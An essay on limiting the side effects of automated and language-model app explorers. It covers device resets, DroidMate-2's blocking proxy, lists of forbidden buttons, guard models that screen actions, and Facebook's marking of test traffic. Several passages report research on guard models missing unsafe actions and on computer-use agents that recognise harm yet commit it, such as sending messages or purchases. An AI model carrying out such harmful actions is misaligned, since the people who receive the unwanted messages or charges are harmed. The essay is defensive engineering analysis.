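In a 2013 talk on SwiftHand, Choi, Necula and Sen pointed out that an app's state is partly local and partly external, for example on a mail server. They left the question "How to clean restart an app?" for future work. Four years later, Choi left email apps out of the SwiftHand tests because they depend on data on other companies' servers, which a tester cannot easily reset. TimeMachine does not restore remote servers either.

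Beechey and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly clean state unrealistic, because resetting a phone doesn't undo a social media post sent from it. They treat the leftover changes as useful for training, since a real phone is never pristine and an agent should learn to cope with that. This is reasonable for leftover files, but it doesn't help people who receive strange messages from the agent.

Restoring the device can make damage outside it worse. Suppose TimeMachine saves a snapshot of a finished email just before Monkey presses Send. If it restores that snapshot ten times and Monkey presses Send each time, the recipient gets ten emails. The restored phone has no record of them, at least until it connects to the server again, so a tester who checks it might think no email was sent. TimeMachine's evaluation could not have shown this problem in email apps, because the apps had no accounts.

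Restoring a phone can also leave it out of sync with the server. If an explorer deletes a draft stored online, restoring the phone brings back the local copy, but the app may remove it again the next time it syncs. The explorer would then see the draft vanish for no visible reason. Dong and colleagues had to check their crash reports by hand and discard those caused by restoring a state rather than by a fault in the app.

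Testers who control both the emulator and the backend can avoid the mismatch. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for phone agents, starts each task from the same emulator snapshot and resets the backend processes that support the apps.

A tester can at least check what a run changed before resetting the phone. *MobileGym* (2026) does this on a simulated phone by comparing the phone's complete state at the beginning and end of a task and reporting any change the task did not call for, such as an unintended message. On a real phone, the comparison would be less complete, because some of the effects are on servers the tester can't read. Saving the list of sent messages and a log of network traffic before each reset would still be worthwhile.

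### Resetting a language-model explorer

Resets work on a language-model explorer's device just as they do on Monkey's, and each one takes the place of fewer actions because the explorer acts much more slowly. At the speeds Zhao and colleagues measured, a 30-second restart takes as long as 38 of Monkey's actions but fewer than two of DroidAgent's. The main reason for avoiding restarts in SwiftHand is therefore much weaker for a language-model explorer, unless the explorer has to work its way back through many screens afterwards.

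A snapshot removes the need to repeat those steps, but a language model that continues from one may have to work out how the app reached that screen. A random tool can continue without knowing this. Graviet and Shah (2026) tested this in *Returning to Development States* on agents that write software. After a failed attempt, a new agent either continued from a snapshot of the first agent's machine or started from the beginning. With the same total budget, agents that started fresh succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts, while those that continued from snapshots succeeded in only six.

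The new agents started with the earlier agent's machine state but without its understanding of that state. Some spent much of their budget rediscovering how things worked, and others kept building on a mistake saved in the snapshot. Snapshots did better in a separate test where important progress was stored in a database. Agents starting from snapshots solved four of five attempts, while agents starting fresh solved none. The agents used a small, inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might work out the state of the machine faster. Graviet works for Daytona, the company that provided the snapshots, which has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

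The obvious remedy for an exploring agent is to store its notes outside the device, with a record of which snapshot they describe. Without that record, the agent may rely on notes about things the reset has erased. For example, an agent that has noted "there is a draft to Maria in the Drafts folder" may look for the draft after a reset, find the folder empty and conclude that the app loses drafts.

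*MobileExplorer* replays earlier steps instead of restoring snapshots because its agent works on a live phone, but replay is less reliable. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of how well phone agents recover from mistakes, had to recreate 80 situations in which an agent had gone wrong. In 15 of them, replaying the recorded actions did not reproduce the same state, often because of changes left by earlier tasks, so the researchers had to rebuild the situation by hand and save it as a snapshot.

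A more serious problem is that an agent may learn little from a perfectly clean app. In an email app with an empty inbox, it can't learn to reply, forward, search or archive, for the same reason that the 2015 tools learned so little about K-9 Mail. Deleting app data and using Test Harness Mode both leave the app empty and sign the agent out. These methods suit testing whether a new user can get started, but they work poorly for learning what the app does in daily use.

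Snapshots are better here because the operator can choose what they contain. GUIRipper let testers prepare several snapshots by hand, for example one with an empty inbox and one with messages. An agent's operator could likewise fill snapshots with invented contacts, conversations and drafts that the agent is free to change or delete. If a snapshot includes a signed-in account, though, the agent can send real messages from that account after every restore.

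The timing of resets matters too. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) describes a system that builds and tests small programs for operating apps. It starts a new emulator from a snapshot for each app, but lets the tests within an app build on each other, so one test can create an item that later tests read, change and delete. Resetting after every action would make this impossible. Resetting only between apps keeps the state that later tests need, but it also lets some unwanted state build up within each app.

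Beechey and colleagues try to avoid most resets by having the agent clean up after itself. Each task has three phases, in which the agent sets up what it needs, such as a file, does the task, and then restores a neutral state, for instance by deleting the file. Between tasks the system only returns to the home screen, with an occasional full reset.

This suits an agent that knows what it is about to change. An explorer often learns what a button does only by pressing it, and it may not notice a change that doesn't appear on the screen, so it can't be relied on to reverse everything. Cleaning up also involves deleting files, and an agent that misremembers which ones it created could delete someone else's. The next reset would repair that mistake on an emulator with invented data, but on someone's own phone the file might be permanently lost.

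## DroidBot and DroidMate-2, which choose actions from the screen

An explorer that can't reliably undo its changes has to avoid harmful ones, so it needs information about a button before pressing it. Monkey uses only coordinates, but DroidBot and DroidMate-2, two research tools for Android, read the screen first and can treat one button differently from another. DroidMate-2 can also intercept what the app does after the press.

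### How DroidBot chooses an action

Android can give a testing program a list of the elements on the screen, with the type and position of each. Li (2016), in *Improving dynamic analysis coverage in Android with DroidBot*, explains that DroidBot uses this list to touch a particular button or text box, whereas Monkey touches a random point. DroidBot also sends apps some signals that normally come from Android, such as the announcement that the phone has started.

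DroidBot builds a map of the app as it explores. *Mining Sandboxes*, by Bao, Le and Lo, describes the map as a graph in which each point is a state of the device and each link is the action that led from one state to another. If DroidBot touches "Weather" in a menu, it adds a link from the menu to the weather page. If it then presses Back, it adds a link in the other direction.

DroidBot then uses the map to choose its next action. In *Improve Dynamic Analysis Coverage in Android with DroidBot*, Li, Lemoine and Gascon give the example of an advertising banner. If the page behind the banner is already on the map, DroidBot skips the banner and picks something that might lead somewhere new. The version Bao and colleagues tested used a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before returning to try another.

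This preference for new screens should reduce repeated side effects, because DroidBot is less likely to press a button again once it has recorded where the button leads. It doesn't prevent side effects from the first press. It may also fail in a messaging app, where each sent message makes the conversation longer. If DroidBot treats the longer conversation as a new screen, it will keep favoring the Send button.

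### DroidBot's safeguards

DroidBot began as a tool for analysing malware. Researchers run malware to see what it does, so DroidBot favoured the actions most likely to trigger its harmful behaviour. On a screen with an Activate button and a Cancel button, it would press Activate.

DroidBot's precautions were in the test environment. Before opening an app, DroidBot filled the phone with fake contacts, call records and text messages and simulated a GPS signal. Li did this because some apps hide their sensitive behaviour on a phone that looks empty, but it also meant that malware stealing the contact list got only fake numbers. DroidBot ran inside DroidBox, a sandbox that logs sensitive operations, though Li does not describe DroidBox blocking any of them.

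One of these tests contains the clearest recorded case of DroidBot doing something risky. The Honeynet Project's *Evaluation Report 2015-07-30 1501* (2015) covers five-minute runs on a malicious app that asked to become a device administrator, a role that can let an app lock or wipe the phone. Only DroidBot's most advanced setting got past the request, presumably by pressing Activate. DroidBox then logged 229 sensitive operations, compared with 47 for Monkey.

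That difference somewhat overstates the danger, because half of it came from the app starting background services, which may be harmless. However, the number of logged data leaks also rose from 7 to 20. The app sent no texts and made no phone calls in any run, but it had not requested Android's permission to do either, so this doesn't show that DroidBot avoids such actions.

In *DroidBot*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) later presented the tool for wider use, including compatibility testing, and stressed that it works without changes to the system or the app. A 2020 version of DroidBot's README describes scripts that set the input for chosen screens, which a tester could probably use to steer DroidBot away from a payment page. The README doesn't describe a list of forbidden buttons, a way to block messages or purchases, or a reset of the device between apps, and it doesn't advise testers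 to keep real accounts off the phone. None of these sources records DroidBot harming anyone outside a test, but its design leaves unwanted messages and purchases possible.

### DroidMate-2's monitoring proxy

*DroidMate-2* (Borges, Hotzkow and Zeller, 2018) describes a tool that explores similarly, picking at random among the elements it has tried least often. In hour-long runs on 11 apps, the tool covered 8% more code than DroidBot, partly because it took two seconds per action instead of three or four.

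DroidMate-2's monitoring proxy, a program that sits between the app and Android, is its more useful part for limiting side effects. An app has to call an Android function to send a text or read the phone's contacts, and the proxy can intercept calls to any function the tester has listed. It can log the call, block it or return a substitute result.

Suppose an explorer testing a shopping app presses a button that texts a discount code to a friend. The app calls Android's function for sending texts and passes it the friend's number and the message.

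If the tester has set the proxy to log this function, it records the call and lets it through, so the friend gets the text. The log shows the tester what happened more reliably than the screen does, but only after the text has been sent.

If the proxy blocks the function, no text message is sent and the app gets a security exception, an error meaning that it lacks permission. The explorer may then see a polite message from the app, or a crash if the developers didn't plan for the error. The crash could be a real fault, since people can refuse an app permission to send texts.

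If the proxy mocks the function, the app continues as if the text message had been sent. The standard mock returns a neutral value, such as zero or an empty string. Android's texting function returns nothing, so its mock simply returns, but an app can also ask Android to notify it once the message has been sent. The mock never provides that notification, so the app may show "Sending" indefinitely. DroidMate-2 lets a tester attach custom code to each function, which could supply the notification, but someone has to know that the app is waiting for it.

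### What the proxy can't intercept

Blocking at the function call, like a package restriction, works regardless of the explorer's assumptions. The proxy also intercepts text messages that the app sends without a button press.

But the proxy covers only the app it is installed in. DroidMate-2 has to insert a little code to activate the proxy when the app starts. If the shopping app passes the discount code to the phone's messaging app, the messaging app makes the call to send it, and the proxy doesn't cover that call.

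Inserting code into other companies' apps is also unreliable. Bao and colleagues tried to add monitoring code to 2,750 Android apps with a different program, DroidFax, and succeeded with only 844. DroidMate-2 makes a smaller change, so it may succeed more often, but its proxy works only on devices and emulators with ARM processors. Apps that check for tampering may also fail to run after any modification.

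A more basic limit is that actions on a server are hard to block selectively. Many messaging apps bypass Android's texting function and send messages over the internet, with the same networking functions that load the conversation, show the contacts' pictures and check for updates. If the tester blocks those functions, the message isn't sent, but most of the app also stops working. To block only the message, the proxy would have to read each request and recognise the ones that send something, and every company formats its requests differently. Ordering a product or deleting an online account raises the same problem.

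The tester must also decide which functions to block. One method, Boxmate, has a testing tool explore an app, records which sensitive functions the app uses, and then blocks all others. Bao and colleagues tested this on 102 pairs of apps, each an ordinary app and a copy with malicious code added. Five testing tools each explored the ordinary version for one minute. The tools' combined list of sensitive functions exposed 77 of the malicious copies, and DroidBot's list alone exposed 68.

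These results concern malware. The method would protect people from an explorer only on later runs, because the first run has to be unrestricted. It would also allow anything the first run did, including texting a friend. An operator could still use the method by running the first exploration on an emulator with invented contacts, then removing texting and calling from the list of allowed functions before running the explorer on a real phone.

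### Mistakes introduced by stand-ins

The 2015 comparison of testing tools left mocking as an open issue. *A Framework for Automated Test Mocking of Mobile Apps* (Fazzini, Gorla and Orso, 2020), which shares two authors with that comparison, proposes MOKA, a system that would automatically write the stand-ins that mocking requires. MOKA had not yet been built.

MOKA would run an app's existing tests and record what the app sends to outside code, such as a request for the phone's location, and what it gets back. It would then search for a short program that produces the same answers. If it found one, it would try the program on new cases and keep improving it. Otherwise it would replay the recorded answers.

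Developers already write many stand-ins by hand. Fazzini and colleagues counted 1,446 in 20 open-source apps. Of these, 441 replaced parts of Android, 155 replaced other third-party code, and most of the rest replaced parts of the app itself. The researchers chose the apps with the most stand-ins, so the average app probably has far fewer.

A stand-in can cause two kinds of error here. One is a false alarm, a fault that no user would ever meet. For example, a stand-in for a calendar might return an appointment that ends before it starts, and the app might crash as a result. Fazzini and colleagues point to an earlier extension of EvoSuite, a program that writes tests automatically. The extension used generated stand-ins to reach more code, but it also produced many false alarms.

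The other error comes from replaying recorded responses, which works only for requests the app has made before. If the recording contains the names for ten student numbers, the stand-in has no response for an eleventh. This is tolerable in a fixed test that always uses the same numbers, but an explorer keeps doing things nobody recorded. A language-model explorer is likely to run into this problem more often, because it can invent a new search or message at every step.

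Like a test flag, a stand-in can mislead an agent that explores to learn. If an app requests the phone's location and gets zero for both latitude and longitude, it will place the phone in the Atlantic, south of Ghana, and the agent might wrongly note that the store finder doesn't work. Notes made with mocked functions therefore need the same kind of label as notes made with the flag on.

### Lists of forbidden buttons

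Testers can also stop the explorer from pressing the button. Miller and colleagues barred a few key combinations in their Mac tests. DroidMate-2 can build a longer exclusion list during the run, adding elements that crash the app or stop the exploration from making progress.

Both lists protect the test, not outsiders. DroidMate-2 would never list a Send button that worked perfectly, however many messages it had sent people. The obvious way to protect outsiders is to list words such as "delete" and "send" and forbid the explorer from touching any element that contains them.

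Such a word list can't recognise a paper-plane icon with no text. Developers can give each element an internal name, such as "send_button", but Borges and colleagues say these names are seldom used. DroidMate-2 identifies an element by its visible text or description if it has one, and otherwise by its pixels in a screenshot. So a tester who has already found the paper plane could ban that exact picture, at least until the company redesigned the icon.

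The list also misses words that are dangerous only in context. The risky button was Activate in the malware test, and it may be labeled OK in a "Delete all messages?" dialog.

The list also blocks many harmless actions. "Deleted items" usually opens a folder, "Sender" may sort the inbox by name, and the delete key on a calculator removes one digit. A tester can make exceptions for a familiar app, but an explorer is meant to operate apps that nobody has described yet.

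*SeerGuard* (2026) provides some evidence that fixed rules do badly. It tested several methods of finding the first unsafe step in recordings of phone agents, and a rule-based method scored only 0.198. Better rules might have scored higher, but they would have had a large gap to close.

### How well language models recognise risky actions

A language model can recognise a paper plane icon as Send and distinguish the Deleted folder from a Delete button. A second model can act as a guard, checking each action before the explorer performs it. Measurements so far suggest that models are considerably better than word lists but still miss a lot.

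The earliest figures are from 2024, when Zhang and colleagues asked five models to rate an action's impact as minimal, moderate or significant. The best, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screen, agreed with the human label 58% of the time. Some of its mistakes resembled those of a word list, such as rating clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history was empty.

The models' accuracy in judging whether an action was reversible ranged from 47% to 67%. This result is hard to interpret because the first two people to label each action agreed on reversibility only 56% of the time. They agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time, so the models' wrong answers about impact are more clearly errors.

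In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. People labelled each action as safe, low-risk or high-risk. For example, adding something to a shopping basket counts as low-risk, while sending an email or posting a review counts as high-risk.

GPT-4o put 57.5% of the actions in the right category. Models that reason at length before answering were somewhat more accurate overall but tended to miss more of the high-risk actions. On social and entertainment sites, OpenAI's o3 caught only about a third of the high-risk actions. A small model the researchers trained on their own examples classified 80% of all actions correctly and caught 76% of the high-risk ones.

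The models flagged some harmless actions as high-risk and missed some risky ones. They often flagged "Checkout" because it sounds like a purchase, although on many sites it only opens the next page. They also flagged filling in the fields of a passport application, where nothing happens until someone presses Submit. A guard like this would stop an explorer from learning about large parts of a site while still letting some real purchases through.

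Even the trained people who labelled the actions sometimes had the same difficulty as an explorer: they couldn't tell how risky an action was without carrying it out. They spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that changed something. Zheng and colleagues told them to carry out an action only if they couldn't otherwise decide how risky it was, and let them change the label after seeing the result. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a model to judge every button from its appearance.

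Newer models still fall short on the published tests. *OSGuard* (2026) tested how well models classify the actions of computer-use agents as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48% of the unsafe actions, and 77% of the actions it flagged as unsafe were unsafe. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines these two measures, it got 0.60 and GPT-5.1 got 0.62. At least one other model scored higher than both. Laboratories have since released much stronger models, which may well do better.

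OSGuard's "unrelated" category is of little use for exploration. Nothing in an app is unrelated to an instruction to explore all of it, so the guard has to rely on recognising danger.

Exploration also gives the guard more chances to fail. Suppose an app has 20 high-risk buttons and the explorer eventually tries them all. A guard that catches 76% of high-risk actions would let through about five. If it caught 95%, it would let through one on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 would be only

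0.95^20 ≈ 36%

This assumes the guard's mistakes are independent. An agent on a single errand might encounter one or two such buttons, so a guard that is good enough for errands may not be good enough for exploring.

Training a model specifically to predict what a button will do seems to help. SeerGuard's 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 76% of questions about the consequences of actions, compared with 61% and 65% for general-purpose models with 78 billion and 235 billion parameters. But a model that correctly predicts the next screen can still miss harm, since a message can upset someone without anything unusual appearing on the sender's phone.

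Sometimes the screen doesn't contain the necessary information. *SEAM* (2026) tested models on pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, which made the same final action harmful in one task and harmless in the other. For example, a coin-cell battery is an ordinary purchase unless it is going to someone whose small child might swallow it. When models had only the page with the final decision and had to choose between going ahead and stopping, they stopped the harmful version just 7 to 12 percentage points more often than the harmless one. The fact about the person was on another page, so the models were being cautious about batteries in general. A stronger model would have the same problem, so a guard also needs the earlier screens.

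An explorer that recognises a danger may still not avoid it. SEAM's subtitle states its main conclusion, that computer-use agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway". This is a good reason to let the guard block actions, rather than only asking the explorer to be careful.

### Irreversible and harmful actions

A guard also needs a definition of risk, and researchers don't agree on one. *Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding* (2025) counts a button as safety-critical only if pressing it can cause harm that a single further step can't undo, and it explicitly excludes logging out. Software testers would rank logging out among the riskiest actions because it ends the test. An explorer's operator might want to block both kinds of action, but a model that has learned one definition won't necessarily enforce the other.

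Reversibility alone is also a poor guide to harm. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that an agent can reverse from those it can only compensate for, such as by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. The cancellation adds a second message, but the recipient has still read the first. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes the same point about compensation and treats an action's severity separately from whether it can be undone.

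*Can You Undo It?* also uses labels assigned in advance instead of predictions. Each tool an agent can call is labeled with one of five reversibility classes, and by default the system asks for approval before an action in the three classes that are hardest to undo. This is more dependable than guessing from a button's appearance, if the labels are correct. But it was designed for software tools with names and fixed functions, and the buttons in someone else's app don't have these labels. Somebody would have to label each button before the agent explored the app, and keep the labels up to date.

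## Sapienz at Facebook and the marking of test traffic

A company that owns both an app and its servers can let an explorer press every button, without labeling the dangerous ones, and have the servers catch the requests that would affect real people. Facebook did this with Sapienz, a testing tool that began as a research project.

### How Sapienz evolves its tests

*Sapienz* (Mao, Harman and Jia, 2016) introduced a tool of the same name that evolves tests for Android apps. Each test is a sequence of 20 to 500 events, such as touches and key presses. Sapienz groups five tests into a suite and works on a population of 50 suites at a time.

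Sapienz first adds code to the app to measure coverage, and collects any text that the programmers wrote into the app. Arcuschin Moreno (2018), in *Una Evaluación Empírica del Enfoque de Sapienz para la Generación Automática*, a thesis that took the tool apart to see which pieces mattered, sets out the steps that follow:

1. Sapienz fills the first 50 suites with random sequences.
2. It runs every sequence on an emulator or a phone, and records each suite's crashes, its coverage and the length of its sequences.
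3. It makes new suites from the old ones. With a probability of 70%, it recombines two suites by swapping some of their sequences. Otherwise it mutates one suite, which can mean exchanging parts of neighbouring sequences or shuffling the events within a sequence.
4. It runs the new suites, compares them with the old ones and keeps the best 50.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, in the standard set-up for an hour or 100 generations, whichever ends first.

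Sapienz is designed to find test suites with more crashes, more coverage and shorter sequences. These aims conflict, and it doesn't combine them into one score. Suite A beats suite B only if A is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. For example, a suite that finds three crashes, covers 40% of the code and averages 200 events per sequence beats one with two crashes, 40% coverage and 250 events. It doesn't beat one with a single crash, 55% coverage and 300 events, because that suite covers more code, so Sapienz may keep both. Among suites that are equally good in this sense, it gives priority to those whose results differ most from the others.

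Some of the events are prewritten patterns of interaction, which the researchers call motif genes. The published version of the tool has one such pattern. It types pieces of the app's own text into the text fields on a screen, then presses the screen's other touchable elements. This is roughly how a person fills in and submits a form, which Monkey would do only by luck.

### Results on live apps

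Mao and colleagues ran Sapienz on 1,000 apps from Google Play and found 558 unique crashes. These were other companies' apps, so a test sequence that submitted a form could have reached a real server. The crash count doesn't show whether this happened, so the study can't be treated as a case of harm without a record of what the tests sent. Mao and colleagues' README for the prototype explains how to install and run it but has no advice about accounts, messages or purchases.

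Arcuschin Moreno ran Sapienz and two variants of it on nine Samsung phones to test a scientific calculator. During the experiments, other software on the phones began to crash, including Contacts, Messaging, Email and the keyboard, probably because of the heavy use. Test results from a phone in this state were unreliable, so Arcuschin Moreno took it out of the experiment, restarted it and waited at least two minutes before using it again. Clearing the calculator's data before each test did not prevent this state pollution.

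### What the evolution added

Sapienz did better than Monkey and Dynodroid in its original evaluation, but later studies cast doubt on the evolutionary part. Arcuschin Moreno tested a variant that replaced evolution with random generation and kept the form-filling pattern. Over 20 one-hour runs of each version, the random version had about a 69% chance of covering more of the calculator's code than Sapienz, and it tended to find more crashes.

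That was one small app. *Algorithm or Representation?* (Arcuschin Moreno, Galeotti and Garbervetsky, 2020), a broader study, found that Sapienz's algorithm did better than other search algorithms, but its coverage was not statistically distinguishable from that of random search. The prewritten patterns improved coverage with either method.

One likely reason is that Sapienz only rearranges the events it started with. Another is that tests run slowly, which limits how many the search can try. A hundred generations of 50 suites with five sequences each come to 25,000 sequences, while Arcuschin Moreno notes that researchers who evolve tests for ordinary code often allow 100,000 attempts for a single branch. *An Empirical Evaluation of Search Algorithms for App Testing* (Sell, Auer and colleagues, 2019) compared several algorithms on ten apps and concluded that the choice of algorithm made little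 difference because test runs were slow. Longer runs don't necessarily help. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Generating Test Suites for Mobile Applications* (Vogel, Tran and Grunske, 2020) found that the search stagnated after about 25 generations because the suites had become too alike.

The way Sapienz selects tests matters more for side effects than how many crashes it finds. Code that sends a message counts towards coverage like any other code, so a test sequence that reaches it is more likely to survive selection. Recombination then copies that sequence into new suites, and Sapienz runs it again. Nobody has measured this, but the design implies that evolution could repeat a harmful action more often than random testing would.

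### The deployment at Facebook

Sapienz came to Facebook in 2017 through a London start-up called Majicke, and went live that September. *Deploying Search Based Software Engineering with Sapienz at Facebook* (Alshahwan, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes how it tested every change engineers added to the code of Facebook's Android app. From February 2018 it also tested changes while other engineers were still reviewing them. In April 2018 the team extended the automated explorer to Messenger, which had hundreds of millions of users.

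Each round of test generation could use many hundreds of emulators for one app. Facebook reported that Sapienz ran tens of thousands of tests a day and that about 75% of its crash reports led to fixes. Alshahwan and colleagues think this percentage is probably a lower bound, because it is hard to confirm that a crash will not recur.

Evolving new tests for every change would have taken too long, so Sapienz evolved tests every half hour on a version of the app with all the latest accepted changes, and stored the useful ones. When an engineer submitted a change, Sapienz ran the relevant stored tests. It also reran tests that had caused a crash, to see how reliably the crash recurred.

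Reusing tests in this way would also repeat their side effects. A stored sequence that posted a comment could post it again each time it was run on another change. The tests ran at too large a scale for anyone to watch the emulators, so Facebook needed protection that worked on every run.

### One marked request

Suppose Sapienz opens a post in the Facebook app on an emulator, types a comment and presses the button to publish it. The app puts the comment in a request and looks up which server to send the request to.

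Sapienz changes the app's list of servers on the emulator so that the app's requests go to a proxy server. The proxy marks each request as coming from Sapienz, which Alshahwan and colleagues call tainting, and forwards it to Facebook's ordinary back-end servers. Those servers can recognise the mark and divert any request that would otherwise affect production, the live system that real users depend on.

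Alshahwan and colleagues don't describe what the servers do with a diverted request, but the ride-hailing company Uber explains its own similar system in more detail. A request from an app usually sets off a chain of others, because the service handling it calls several more. Uber attaches the mark when the request enters its network, and each service has to copy it onto every request it makes as a result. Queued messages and stored data also have to carry the mark.

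The Facebook comment shows why the mark must be copied from one request to the next. The service that saves the comment may send a request to another service to notify the post's author. If that second request lacks the mark, the notification service will handle it as real traffic, and the author will get a phone notification about a comment that doesn't exist.

Uber (2024) describes two ways to store test data. Its software either sends the data to a separate store or saves it in the live database with a label so that ordinary searches can leave it out. *Preproduction Deploys* (2021) describes a version of the first method, in which the code that reads and writes data checks each request and chooses between the live database and a copy. The copy is refreshed regularly, for instance once a day, and sensitive information is removed from it.

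### What marking can do that a reset can't

Resetting the emulator would leave the comment on Facebook's server, where people could read it. Marking the comment as test traffic lets the server deal with it before anyone sees it.

Marking also avoids DroidMate-2's difficulty in telling harmful network requests from harmless ones. Facebook's proxy marks every request, and the servers, which have to interpret the requests anyway, determine which ones to divert.

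Alshahwan and colleagues say that, apart from the marking, the version of the app under test had the same functions as the one Facebook's employees tried out on their own phones. It therefore also ran the risky code that an app checking isUserAMonkey would skip.

All of this should also work for a language-model explorer, because how the explorer chose the button makes no difference to the servers. The model can't see the mark, so it has no reason to behave differently because of it. But the change to the server list covers requests from the Facebook app, so a model that opened Facebook in the phone's web browser would probably send unmarked requests. Forcing all of the emulator's traffic through the proxy would prevent this.

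What the servers do after they recognise the mark also affects what an exploring agent learns. If they discard a marked comment, the agent does not see it appear and may note that commenting is broken. If they save it where only test accounts can see it, the agent sees it under the post, as an ordinary user would, and correctly notes that commenting works. Uber's separate stores are therefore better suited to learning, although Uber built them for testing.

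Sapienz would also have benefited from realistic accounts. Some faults appear only if a user already has a friend or has replied to someone's post, and Alshahwan and colleagues listed the search for such conditions as an open problem. Facebook's WW simulation, which grew out of Sapienz, populates the platform with bots that can interact with one another.

### What marking requires and what it misses

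Marking test traffic takes a lot of work from the owner of the servers. Uber wants test activity kept separate in the storage, queues, settings, logs and performance measurements of every service that a test might reach, including services that nobody is testing. Its main systems have more than 1,000 services. With marked logs, engineers can filter out the tests, which might otherwise set off false alarms or distort the data that Uber uses to train its models.

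Some kinds of damage don't depend on what a request contains. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which engineers replay recorded requests to test changes to the recommendation system. The experiments don't involve Sapienz or any other app explorer, but they show what test traffic can do to the servers behind an app. In one case, replayed requests repeatedly triggered a hidden fault in a shared ranking service and kept crashing its servers. In another, a faulty change sent badly formed data to a shared prediction service, and the affected servers couldn't work again until someone restarted them. Replayed requests for an outdated model also made the model look as if it was still in use, which delayed its removal.

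A mark helps engineers trace such problems only if every service records it. In the first case, the crash reports identified the failing service but not the experiment responsible, so the engineers had to find the experiment before they could stop it. Nadgowda and colleagues say that tracing is most reliable for the service that made the last call and gets weaker further down the chain.

Meta's strongest protection is to send the test traffic to separate copies of a service. Over 90 days, programs in the copies of the ranking service crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the ones that handled real users, though many of these were repeats of the same crash. Where copies would be too expensive, Meta confines the traffic to a few servers or monitors the shared service and cancels experiments that seem to be causing trouble. Cancellation typically came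 one or two minutes after the first sign of a problem, which is soon enough to limit an outage but would be far too late to stop a message from being sent.

Sapienz looks for inputs that crash an app, and some of those inputs could presumably disrupt a server too. A language-model explorer is slow, so it is much less likely to overload a server unless its operator runs hundreds of copies.

### Exploring someone else's service

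Anyone can route an agent's traffic through a proxy that marks it, but the mark has no effect on another company's servers unless that company has programmed them to handle it. The agent's operator therefore needs the company's help, usually in the form of a test environment, a separate version of the service where the agent's actions have no real effect.

Some of Uber's services send money transfer requests to a bank, and Uber can't make the bank's servers recognize its marks. In its account, Uber suggests that when a marked request reaches the point of contacting the bank, the service should either use a stand-in or contact the bank's own test system, "if one is available for testing". So even a large company with its own marking system depends on the vendor once a request leaves its network.

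Payment companies often provide a test mode. Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, has one with its own access keys and a set of made-up card numbers. A developer can go through a whole purchase, including a refused card or a refund, without moving any money. An agent could safely explore a shop that runs in this mode.

But only the shop can choose the mode, so an agent exploring a live shop can't switch it to test mode. If the agent enters one of the made-up card numbers there, the payment fails, and the agent sees how the shop handles a refused card but never reaches the pages that follow a purchase. Test mode also covers only the payment. The shop's own software may still email a confirmation or send the order to a warehouse for packing after a test payment, unless the shop's developers have prevented it.

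Test environments also tend to drift from the real service. Uber found that one developer's faulty change could break its former shared test environment for everyone. It also lists as problems the cost of running a second copy of everything and the difficulty of keeping the two the same. A vendor has even less reason to maintain a copy for outsiders. An agent that learns an app in an outdated test environment may look for buttons that the live version has moved, and it won't detect the error until it uses its notes on a real account.

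If the vendor offers nothing, an operator could build an imitation of the service. *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (2016) describes a tool that produces plausible replies to a program's requests without a full model of the service behind them. The tool was meant for companies whose software depends on systems they can't safely use for testing. But an explorer could learn something false from this imitation, as from other stand-ins.

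The easiest option is to give the agent its own accounts. Uber also relies on test accounts, because most of its services let a request affect only the account that made it, so most side effects stay within the test account. An operator could open two accounts on a messaging service and have the agent send messages only between them. This needs no change to the service, although some services forbid accounts that don't belong to a real person.

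Test accounts don't help where a service connects strangers. Uber treats the software that matches customers with drivers as an exception that needs separate protection, because an ordinary test account could otherwise summon a real driver. An agent on someone else's platform also risks involving real people whenever it publishes a post, joins a group or offers something for sale. Without the owner's help, it has no equivalent of Uber's separate store for the results.

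## Facebook's WW simulation and its read-only and writing bots

Storing test data separately keeps an explorer's stray comments away from real people, but it leaves the explorer with no other users to interact with. Facebook solved this by populating part of its platform with bots, programs that act as users. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes this simulation, named WW. The bots message, befriend and try to scam one another on the same software that runs the real Facebook.

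### How the bots acted

Each bot had a test account that didn't belong to a real person. The simplest bots explored the platform by picking actions at random from a fixed list, much as Monkey does on a phone. Others followed rules or used reinforcement learning. For example, a scammer bot earned rewards for finding suitable victims, while the victims followed rules that imitated how likely targets behave. Facebook could then look for changes to the platform that made the scammer less successful.

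Ordinary tests usually keep test accounts apart because contact between them makes results less predictable. WW encouraged contact to find faults that one user alone would never trigger. As many as a quarter of Facebook's most damaging faults were of this kind. In Messenger, bots that just kept sending each other messages revealed some of them.

WW's bots called Facebook's back-end code directly, without the screens or web requests that an app would use, which limits the comparison with other explorers. WW's programmers chose the list of operations, such as sending a friend request, so they could know what each one did before the run, while an explorer working from a screen has to find out. The bots also couldn't press the wrong button, leave a draft on a phone or trigger something the app does by itself, such as showing a contact that someone is typing. WW is therefore useful for thinking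 about effects on servers and other people, but not about changes to a device.

### Actions and observations

Ahlgren and colleagues define an action as a "potentially state-changing operation" that a bot can perform on the platform. An observation is a look at the platform's state that doesn't change it, and an event is a change of state that some set of users can see.

Reading a message can be more than an observation, because it may also update a notification to show that the message has been read. Ahlgren and colleagues therefore treat getting the message as an action, which happens once, and reading its text as an observation. The bot can repeat the observation without changing anything, provided the message allows more than one reading.

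Suppose an account has three unread messages and a bot opens one. The unread count drops to two, and rereading the message doesn't change it again. The next run starts with two unread messages instead of three, so the bot has caused state pollution just by reading.

Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* how Sapienz now explores Meta's apps through their ordinary screens, signed in to accounts whose history WW generated. They warn that repeated tests can open all of an account's new messages and leave no notifications to read, which might lower coverage, so Meta retires each account after a set number of tests.

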